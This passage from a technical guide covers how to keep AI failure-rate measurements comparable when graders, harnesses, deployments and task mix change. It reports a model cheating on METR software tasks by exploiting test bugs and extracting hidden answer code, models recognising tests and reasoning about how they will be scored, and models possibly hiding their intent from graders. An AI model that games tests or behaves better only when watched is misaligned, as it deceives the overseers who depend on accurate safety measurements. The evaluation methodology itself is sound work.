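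Amending the rule changes what the developer is counting, so even a perfect grader would report a different frequency. The other changes affect how often the grader makes mistakes, and the developer can correct for those mistakes if it knows the error rates.

### How grading errors change the count

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The flagged runs include both real failures and false alarms:

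observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model graders. The correction assumes that the grader does better than chance, meaning that it flags a larger share of real failures than of clean runs (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

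Small changes in specificity matter a great deal when failures are rare. In this example, an agent fails in 0.376% of 100,000 runs, and a new grader has the same sensitivity as the old one, 80%, but a slightly lower specificity:

| Specificity | Real failures flagged | Clean runs flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 301 | 199 | 0.50% |
| 99.6% | 301 | 398 | 0.70% |

The observed rate rises by 40% although the agent is no worse. If the developer corrected the second result with the old grader's specificity, it would estimate a true rate of 0.63% and conclude that failures had become two thirds more common. A large fall in sensitivity, from 80% to 60%, would have a smaller effect, lowering the observed rate only from 0.50% to 0.42% with specificity at 99.8%.

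To estimate these error rates, the developer needs a calibration set of transcripts that people have labelled carefully. If the grader wrongly flags 2 of 1,000 clean transcripts, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.72%. With an observed rate of 0.50%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.6%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. With 40 false alarms in 20,000 clean transcripts, the range for the corrected rate narrows to 0.29% to 0.45%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to divide the calibration set between positive and negative examples that shortens the interval. When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should usually go to clean transcripts.

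The developer can also have people review every flagged run, which removes the false alarms directly. In 10,000 runs, they would have only about 50 flags to check. Missed failures are harder to find. About eight would remain among the 9,950 unflagged runs, so a reviewer would have to read more than 1,300 on average to find one.

Calibration sets in published work are often much smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, so their interval reflected uncertainty in both. This approach works for a common property, but a grader that flagged 3 of every 94 clean runs would be nearly useless for a failure that occurs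 in 0.376% of runs, because about nine in ten of its flags would be false.

The correction also fails when the grader misses most failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the grader is little better than chance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that in one test of agents that carry out transactions, a model grader with a sensitivity of about 20% flagged nothing, leaving no observed rate to scale up. A developer that has measured the sensitivity well can still bound the true rate by dividing the rule-of-three bound by the sensitivity. For 10,000 independent runs without a flag, a sensitivity of 20% raises the upper bound from 0.03% to 0.15%. The paper's conclusion that a near-zero rate from such a grader reveals nothing about the true rate is therefore too strong in that case.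 But the paper measured sensitivity over patterns of error, not over single turns, and a grader that never recognises a certain kind of failure provides no bound on it.

Even a frozen grader can become less accurate when the system changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a developer can reuse a calibration for a different model only by assuming that the grader's error rates stay the same. A grader might recognise 80% of leaks in which the agent copies a file's text but only 30% of those in which it summarises the text. If the old version of the agent only copied and the new one summarises in half of its leaks, the grader's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 55%. The observed rate would drop from 0.50% to 0.41% even though the agent leaks just as often. Williams and colleagues, whose graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's private reasoning, warn that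 future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Either change could make a new model look more honest.

As a precaution, the developer can have people label a fresh random sample of transcripts in every round. The developer can then take the failure rate that people found in the sample and add the grader's rate on all runs minus its rate on the sample. If people find failures in 0.4% of the sample, and the grader flags 0.6% of the sample and 0.5% of all runs, the full adjustment gives 0.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method that chooses how much of the adjustment to apply so as to reduce the variance. PPI++ doesn't depend on old error rates, but at these frequencies a sample of 1,000 would contain only about four failures.

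### Scoring the same transcripts twice

Overlap scoring directly measures the effect of a new grader. The developer has both the old and new graders score the same transcripts, preferably from both rounds. It must have saved everything the graders need to see, including tool calls, file contents and any private reasoning. It must also do the scoring before the old grader becomes unavailable, because a hosted model may be withdrawn at short notice and an employee may leave.

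Scoring should be blind. The developer mixes old and new transcripts and removes dates, version names and earlier verdicts, so that a rater who expects the new version to be safer cannot favour it. Model graders should be blinded too, since a version name in a transcript could influence their verdicts. A person who knows the failure rule well then settles any cases where the graders disagree.

These are possible results for 10,000 transcripts from each round:

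| | Flagged in round 1 | Flagged in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 50 | 51 |
| New grader | 70 | 71 |

Without the overlap, the developer would have compared 50 with 71 and reported a 42% increase, although both graders' results show almost no change in the agent. If the new grader had flagged 100 transcripts in the second round while the old one flagged 51, the new version of the agent might be failing in a way the old grader could not recognise. People should then read the transcripts that only the new grader flagged.

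Because both graders scored the same transcripts, the developer can use the same paired test it would use to compare two rounds. If both graders flagged 46 transcripts from the first round, the old one alone flagged another 4, and the new one alone flagged another 24, the two-sided p-value is about 0.0002. Treating the graders' totals, 50 and 70, as counts from separate samples would give about 0.07. The developer should also run the old grader twice on the same transcripts, since a model grader's verdicts can vary from run to run.

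When the graders are people, scoring everything twice may cost too much. The new rater can instead score all 50 flagged transcripts and a random 1,000 of the 9,950 unflagged ones. If she flags 2 of those 1,000, the estimate for all 9,950 is about 20 flags, with a 95% interval of 2 to 72. A sample of this size can detect a rater who is much stricter than the first, but not one who is slightly stricter.

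If the old grader is no longer available, the new one can rescore the old transcripts. Both rounds then share a standard, though the developer won't know how the old standard differed. Rescoring also helps when a rule changes. If the team decides that links count as leaks, for example, it can search the earlier transcripts for links and publish each round's frequency under both versions of the rule.

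### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American pupils, shows what can happen when measurement changes without enough overlap between the old and new methods. In 1986, reading scores appeared to have fallen sharply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. The 17-year-olds' apparent loss equalled about two years of normal progress. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said the whole world would have noticed if the drops were real. State officials and publishers of other tests had seen no similar decline. NAEP delayed its report and looked for causes, including whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing had upset the pupils.

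In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the many changes to the assessment itself, and the existing data were not enough to measure how much those changes had affected the scores. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* reports that NAEP had kept conditions similar to earlier years for some "bridge samples" of pupils, but this did not prevent the problem.

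A panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and answered more background questions. The panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils most, since the gap between high and low scores had widened. It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real because schools were teaching less phonics. The other members replied that a curriculum does not change that fast.

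To find out, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils in 1988. Apart from sampling error, any difference between the two sets of results would come from the test. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes part of it to changes in the order of the questions. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of its trend report.

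NAEP's questions had stayed the same and still gave different results, so keeping the wording of the failure rule fixed may not be enough either. A rater who sees a borderline transcript after 50 serious leaks may judge it more leniently than one who sees it after 50 clean runs. Both graders in an overlap should therefore see the transcripts under the same conditions. NAEP could not test the pupils of 1984 again, but an AI developer that saved its transcripts can have a new grader score exactly what the old AI system did.

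NAEP afterwards split into two assessments, one that can change with the curriculum and one that reuses the same booklets and procedures to measure long-term trends. A developer could likewise update one grader to recognise new kinds of failure and keep another unchanged for comparison. The unchanged grader's accuracy would still need checking, since results can shift even when the test stays the same. Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because the news covered the subject more, not because pupils knew more science.

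### Agreement and rare failures

NAEP also guards against changes in its scorers. According to its technical documentation, new scorers must first qualify on answers from earlier years. When pupils give a new type of answer, staff record how they applied the scoring guide to it. Trainers must keep a team from drifting away from the standard, partly by using sets of calibration answers. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) describes three further checks: a second scorer rescores a random share of the answers, supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work, and current scorers regrade answers from an earlier assessment. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* shows that in 2020, scorers regraded reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012.

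For questions with two or three possible scores, NCES wants agreement with the old scores to be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year. This comparison allows for ordinary disagreement between scorers, but an 8-point limit would be far too loose for rare failures. If two graders each flag 50 of 10,000 transcripts and none of the same ones, they still agree on the other 9,900, or 99%. A grader that never flags anything would agree with each of them on 99.5% of the transcripts.

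Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is about zero when the graders share no flags and about 0.50 when they share 25. NCES expects kappa to be above 0.7 for questions with two or three possible scores and investigates questions that fall short.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common failures are as well as on the quality of the grader. Comparing a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8% to perfect labels gives these values:

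| Share of transcripts with a failure | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 |
| 0.376% | 0.69 |
| 0.0376% | 0.22 |

The same grader could meet NCES's limit on transcripts that the developer had selected for failures and fail to meet it on ordinary ones. It is more useful to report how many of the old grader's flags the new grader repeated, how many flags it added, and how many of each a careful reviewer confirmed. These counts show whether the new grader is missing failures or raising false alarms.

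### Separating strict raters from difficult scenarios

When several people divide the scoring between them, a high rate of flags may come from a strict rater or from scenarios that cause many failures. Educational testers separate the two with statistical models. A simple version for failures is:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = scenario effect + system effect + rater effect

Here *P* is the probability that a given rater flags a given transcript. The scenario effect is higher for scenarios that produce more failures, the system effect for versions of the system that fail more often, and the rater effect for stricter raters. If rater B's estimated odds of flagging a transcript are twice rater A's, then A has about a 6% chance of flagging a transcript that B has a 12% chance of flagging.

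The model can separate these effects only if the raters' work overlaps, so both raters should score some transcripts from each version. If A scores every transcript from the old version and B scores every transcript from the new one, no calculation can show whether the new version or the new rater produced the extra flags. The model also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict on every scenario, and it cannot show whether A or B is applying the rule correctly. For rare failures, there may also be too few flags to estimate a rater's strictness with any precision.

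The scoring company Measurement Inc. describes a study that used related models to look for drift between rounds of school testing. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, while raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved pupils' final scores by less than one point. This is reassuring for exams but not for estimates of rare failures. A drop in specificity of 0.2 percentage points would barely affect an exam average, but it could raise an estimated failure frequency by 40%.

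### Results that depend on the scoring rule

The largest differences in scoring can come from the rule itself. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. The model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup, and the estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

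| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on. Even under the standard rule, cheating that METR did not detect counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

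A failure count can depend on the scoring rule, just as a time horizon, which measures capability, can. In the file-sending example, scorers might disagree about runs in which the mail filter blocked the message. A developer should therefore record what happened in each run separately from the verdict. With a record such as "sent a link, filter blocked it", anyone can apply a different rule later without rereading the whole transcript. The developer should also report the number of disputed runs and the failure frequency under each reasonable rule.

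OpenAI changed its graders after publishing GPT-5's system card in August 2025, so Williams and colleagues recomputed the model's failure rates on the Challenging Prompts, the selected prompts described earlier, when they compared forecasting methods. Otherwise, a difference between graders could have been mistaken for a difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The grader difference would have directly affected nine of the 27 comparisons, as well as one of the three points behind each forecast for GPT-5.4. GPT-5's failure rates in real use did not need the same correction because Williams and colleagues had labelled all the real and simulated conversations with the same type of grader. Their table lists only the recomputed rates for the selected prompts, so it does not show how much the new graders changed the results.

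For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 through the July simulation, which put both models on the same measure. A system card that compares a new model with an old one should state whether the same graders scored both and, if not, how much the graders differed in their scoring.

### Replacing the experts

Expert scenario ratings are harder to keep comparable because there is no transcript to rescore. If an expert who estimated one leak per 100,000 tasks leaves and her successor estimates one per 20,000, the risk may have grown fivefold, or the two may judge the same evidence differently.

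Written reasons help to distinguish some of these cases. The first expert might have written that about 1% of tasks involve an outside recipient and that the mail filter stops most attachments. Her successor can check both statements. If the share has risen to 5%, the new rating reflects a change in use. If both statements still hold, the experts' judgement probably differs. The successor should give his own rating before reading her reasons, to avoid anchoring.

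Calibration questions test how well each expert estimates quantities that the developer can look up, such as the number of messages the filter blocked last month. An expert might give a range for each of 20 such quantities and be 90% confident in each range. If only 12 ranges contain the right answer, the expert is overconfident, and the developer should treat the ranges in the scenario ratings as too narrow. Asking each new panel similar questions shows whether its members are better or worse calibrated than those they replaced. The questions are a weaker test of how well members judge very rare failures, because there are few answers to look up.

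If the developer replaces only some of the experts in each round, successive panels overlap. If the old and new members independently rate the same ten scenarios from the same evidence, and the newcomers' ratings are typically five times as high, the developer can report this factor next to the new frequencies. It shouldn't automatically divide the new ratings by five, because the newcomers may be right. The developer has to arrange this comparison before the departing experts leave, because they need to take part.

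## When the model's tools or its deployment change

A measured failure frequency can change between rounds even if the same graders apply the same rule. The model may behave differently, or the developer may have changed the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and limits its time. Users may have started to bring different tasks. The model may also have become better at recognising tests, and behave better only when it recognises one.

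These causes have different consequences for a safety case. A better harness prevents leaks only if the deployed agent uses it. If the model has only become better at recognising tests, it will leak as many files in real use as before.

### Crossing models with harnesses

Suppose the file-sending agent fails in 2.0% of runs in the spring and 1.2% in the autumn, on the same scenarios. In between, the company replaced both the model and the harness. It can separate the two effects with a crossed comparison, which runs each model in each harness:

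| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| New model | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The new model fails 1.5 times as often as the old one in either harness, and the new harness prevents 60% of failures with either model. The agent improved only because of the new harness, and it would leak less if the company kept that harness and went back to the old model.

The two effects can be multiplied here (2.0% × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2%) because the harness has the same proportional effect on both models. If the new model instead failed in only 1.0% of runs in the old harness, it would be safer than the old model in the old harness but less safe in the new one. Which model is safer would then depend on the harness, which statisticians call an interaction.

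Sometimes the new model can't run in the old harness, perhaps because it needs a feature the harness lacks. The company can still compare the two models in the new harness, which matters most for deployment, and measure how the new harness changed the old model's failure rate. But it can't tell whether the new model would have failed in 1.0% or 3.0% of runs in the old harness, so it doesn't know whether the new harness made that model safer. The missing result would be 3.0% if the new harness changed both models' failure rates by the same proportion, or 2.4% if it changed them by the same number of percentage points. The company can't tell from the other three results which assumption is right.

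If the old model never ran in the new harness either, the company has only the spring and autumn results and can't separate the effects at all. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes such a case at Nubank, a digital bank. Between the third and fourth versions of a customer-support agent, Nubank replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 and added tools for looking up and changing a customer's delivery address. Comparing the two versions' scores in real use can't show how much of any difference came from the model.

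### How much the harness matters

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday assistant tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could not run in the Hermes harness unless the researchers modified Hermes, so they compared the harnesses using the other 11 models. If they had assumed no interaction between model and harness, they would have estimated the missing pass rate at about 40%. But the other models' pass rates in Hermes typically differed from their own averages by two or three percentage points, so this estimate could easily be wrong by five points.

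Among the 11 models, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and the choice of harness only 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from interaction between the two and chance. The model's share was large partly because the comparison included some weak models. Among the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the harness's share rose to 16.5%. Changing the harness could also reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's in a harness called Pi, but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code.

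Interactions between model and harness may matter more for safety. Koc and colleagues also counted runs that broke a safety criterion, for example by disclosing a private calendar entry. Differences between models accounted for 75.5% of the variation in these failures and differences between harnesses for 4.7%, which leaves about 20% for interaction and chance. A developer who adjusted every model's failure rate by a harness's average effect could therefore miss most of that harness's effect on a particular model.

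The average effect is also hard to interpret. Safety failures were 3.0 percentage points more common in Claude Code than in Codex, but the gap was only 0.5 points among runs that left files behind. An answer can also fail a safety criterion by omitting a required precaution, so much of the 3-point gap may reflect unfinished work rather than harmful actions.

A harness can change the exposure as well as the number of failures. OpenAI's three models made 144% to 184% more tool calls in Claude Code than their average across the harnesses. Suppose a developer measured failures per tool call and moved these models from an average harness to Claude Code. If the number of failures per task stayed the same, the models would appear about 60% safer. Measuring failures per task would avoid this error.

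*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the effect of a scaffold, a harness that organises a model's work into steps, can depend strongly on the model. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, using direct questions and three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, which divides a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. But on questions that test whether a model flatters the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

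Map-reduce also changed the test, because the scaffold usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed a question to the copies. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the same questions with and without options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also needed different scoring methods. A developer should therefore check what the model receives in each harness before attributing a difference in scores to the model's behaviour.

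Results on individual scenarios can change even when the average barely moves. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four coding models through 58 series of requests, first in a simple harness and then in three others. Depending on the model and harness, 67% to 90% of the series got the same verdict as in the simple harness. Chance explains some of the differences, so a crossed comparison should also repeat runs in the same harness.

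### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

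The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings. Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest setting, a 36-point difference, and 38.6% and 98.4% at the medium setting, a 60-point difference. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning turned off.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with preserved reasoning and compressed conversations, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

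| | Standard harness | Preserved reasoning and compression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The model accounts for 55 to 62 points of the 92-point gap between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the harness accounts for the other 30 to 37, depending on which change comes first. This split is approximate because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, and its setup may have differed from the Provider Adapter.

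The harness raised both models' scores by about the same number of percentage points, but it reduced Sol's shortfall from a perfect score by a third and Astra's by more than 99%. A developer who counts successes could therefore see almost no interaction between model and harness, even though the interaction is very large when measured by failures.

ARC Prize says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and labels their results separately. A developer estimating a failure frequency should use the harness the deployed system will have. A developer making an inability argument should use the strongest harness that users or attackers could give the model, because tests with a weaker one could miss a dangerous ability.

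A harness built around known scenarios may also fail to help with others. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, running in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A developer who adjusts a harness until the agent passes the frozen scenarios should test that harness on new ones.

### Separating a poor simulation from a change in conversations

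A test can misrepresent real use even when the developer tries to copy it closely. Williams and colleagues had forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates by letting it answer messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. To find out why some forecasts were wrong, they later let GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in the same simulated environment. This divides the error of each forecast into two parts:

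forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on own conversations / real rate) × (forecast / simulated rate on own conversations)

The first ratio compares simulated and real answers in the same population of conversations, so apart from chance it measures how faithful the environment is. The second measures the effect of using the older model's conversations in the same environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a failure rate and the older conversations raise it by 60%, the forecast is only 20% too low, so both the environment and the conversations look better than they are.

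The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The actual worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. If the conversations account for at most a factor of 2.5, the environment accounts for at least a factor of about 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated answers with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

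This is encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment but cannot know future conversations. But the developer can calculate this split only after release, when the new model has its own conversations. Before release, the developer can run the current model on its own conversations and compare the resulting failure rates with the known real ones. Using that comparison to correct the new model's forecast assumes that the environment distorts both models' failure rates by the same factor, which is a weak assumption if the new model uses its tools differently.

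### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's environment is much harder to copy than a chat, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The developer often can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

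Williams and colleagues instead had a second model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical tool call;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
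- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge the real and simulated continuations of the same session and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

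Simulated and real failure rates could differ even if a judge can't tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. If the simulator misrepresented one tool response in 1,000, and that response was the one that could lead the agent to delete data, the judge's score would hardly change. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may miss the same errors that the simulator makes. Williams and colleagues got more direct evidence by running GPT-5.4 on its own recorded sessions, and found failure rates similar to the real ones. But the original session becomes less useful when a new model takes a very different path through the task.

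Alcobaça and colleagues simulated both customers and tools for Nubank's support agent. They report a high correlation between simulated and real scores for four deployed versions of the agent. With only four versions, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. They also note that simulated tools do not test the real systems behind them. For example, the simulation would not reveal a bug in the bank's address system that saved a new address to the wrong account.

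### Variation within a single deployment

A model's failure rate in real use can change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly failure rates varied within each deployment before GPT-5.4 with how much rates changed from one deployment to the next. For the typical category of failure, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Only the categories with the largest changes varied more between deployments.

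The researchers caution that OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's instructions and made other changes during these deployments. Chance must have contributed too. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations covered a little over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and that count could easily double by chance.

A developer who compares one week before a release with one week after it could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Plotting several weeks on each side would help show whether the difference is unusual. Forecasts may also improve if the developer uses only the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period to get broader coverage, but later thought recent data might have been better.

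### Reweighting when the mix of use changes

If the mix of tasks changes, the developer can recalculate the overall failure frequency from the rates it has already measured. In the earlier example, the agent failed in 0.05% of ordinary requests, 1% of long agent tasks and 30% of hostile requests. Suppose long tasks grow from 4.9% to 20% of use and ordinary requests shrink to match:

| Stratum | Failure rate | Old share | Old contribution | New share | New contribution |
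|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.05% | 95% | 0.0475% | 79.9% | 0.040% |
| Long agent tasks | 1% | 4.9% | 0.049% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Hostile requests | 30% | 0.1% | 0.030% | 0.1% | 0.030% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.1265% | 100% | 0.270% |

The overall failure rate more than doubles with no change in the model. At 50,000 tasks a day, the company should expect about 135 failures a day instead of 63. Even if a new version halved the failure rate on long tasks, the total would still rise to 0.17%. The developer should compare both versions on the same mix of tasks to judge the new version, and use the current mix to predict the number of failures.

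Reweighting also makes the total failure rate more sensitive to errors in the estimated rates for the strata that grow. The 1% rate for long tasks came from 10 failures in 1,000 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. With the other rates held at their estimates, that interval puts the total between 0.10% and 0.17% under the old mix, and between 0.17% and 0.44% under the new one. The company should therefore test more long tasks as they become more common, and check whether they are still the same kind of task. The 1% rate may not hold if people start assigning work that takes ten times as many steps.

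*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) applies the same idea to individual self-driving cars. The method estimates each car's mix of driving conditions from that car's trips, but takes the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet, which has far more data. It can show that one car exceeds a safety limit even though the fleet meets it. Popov demonstrates this on invented examples because the accident databases he examined were not detailed enough.

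An AI developer could likewise publish the failure rate for each stratum and let customers apply their own mix. A law firm that uses the agent for long tasks 60% of the time, with the same 0.1% of hostile requests, would calculate a failure rate of 0.65%, about five times the rate under the original mix. This assumes that the firm's long tasks are about as risky as everyone else's.

### Uses that had no stratum before

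Reweighting cannot predict failures in a use that the developer has never tested, because there is no failure rate to multiply by its share. Suppose the company gives the agent a tool for paying invoices, and payments become 2% of its tasks. Their failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%, so they could add up to 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is 16 times the original total. The old data don't support assuming that payments fail only as often as ordinary requests, which would add just 0.001 percentage points.

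The company has to test payments separately. After 300 independent payment tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for the payment failure rate, so payments would add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This may be enough to estimate the overall rate, but not to show that the agent is safe to make large payments. The company must also extend the failure rule to cover a payment to the wrong supplier, and test some ordinary requests again, because the agent might now use the payment tool when nobody asked it to.

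Deployment simulation has the same limit. Old conversations rarely contain requests for a tool that didn't exist, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in a model's capabilities. A developer can detect some new uses by regularly checking what share of logged tasks fits none of its strata. If that share rises from 1% to 5%, the old frequency applies to less of real use, even if the measured rate in every stratum is unchanged.

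### Contamination of a reused set

Contamination, the leak of scenarios into training data, can affect even an unpublished test set. ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" because it has to send the tasks to the companies whose models it tests. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

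ARC Prize also compares scores on the semi-private tasks with scores on public ones, which anyone can use for training. If the gap narrows, models may have begun to learn the semi-private tasks too. This warning sign stops working when models approach 100% on both sets, because the gap then narrows whether or not any tasks have leaked.

A developer can check its own scenario set for contamination by writing a twin of each scenario, with the same structure but different names, files and wording. Suppose that, out of 200 scenarios, the model fails one in both forms, two only in the original and 14 only in the twin. If the two forms were equally difficult, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.004. The twins might be harder, so the developer should also run both forms on an older model that could not have seen the originals. If the older model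 fails equally often on both, the likelier explanation is that the originals leaked or that repairs to the newer model targeted them.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the scenarios. Williams and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether each recorded conversation was a test, checked whether GPT-5.2's private reasoning mentioned an evaluation of its alignment, and looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

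| Sign | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The traditional tests were often easy to recognise because they used exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Most false alarms in real traffic involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

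These measurements can show how much awareness might distort a failure frequency. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, fails at a rate *f* when it doesn't, and recognises a share *a* of the scenarios regardless of their difficulty:

measured failure rate = (1 − *a*) × *f*

If GPT-5.2 had recognised 98.9% of the scenarios as tests while working on them, the measured rate would be about one-ninetieth of the true rate. If it had recognised only the 26.8% in which its reasoning mentioned an evaluation, the measured rate would be about a quarter too low. The true error is hard to determine because a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice it during a task, and a model that does notice may not mention it in its reasoning. In the simulated deployments, the model could identify a test when asked in at most 14% of conversations (2.6 times 5.38%), so under the same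 assumptions the measured rate would be at most 14% too low.

The simulated conversations in this comparison came from GPT-5.2 itself. A conversation that an older model began may look more unusual to a newer model that has to continue it, so developers should measure awareness again for each forecast.

Awareness of being tested can also create a false trend. Suppose an old model recognises 10% of the scenarios as tests and a new one recognises 60%, and both fail 2% of the time when they don't recognise the test and never when they do. The measured failure rate falls from 1.8% to 0.8% with no improvement in real use. A developer should therefore report signs of awareness alongside the failure rate in every round. Excluding the runs that show these signs would not fully fix this, because the remaining scenarios may be easier or harder than the excluded ones.

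### When to link two series

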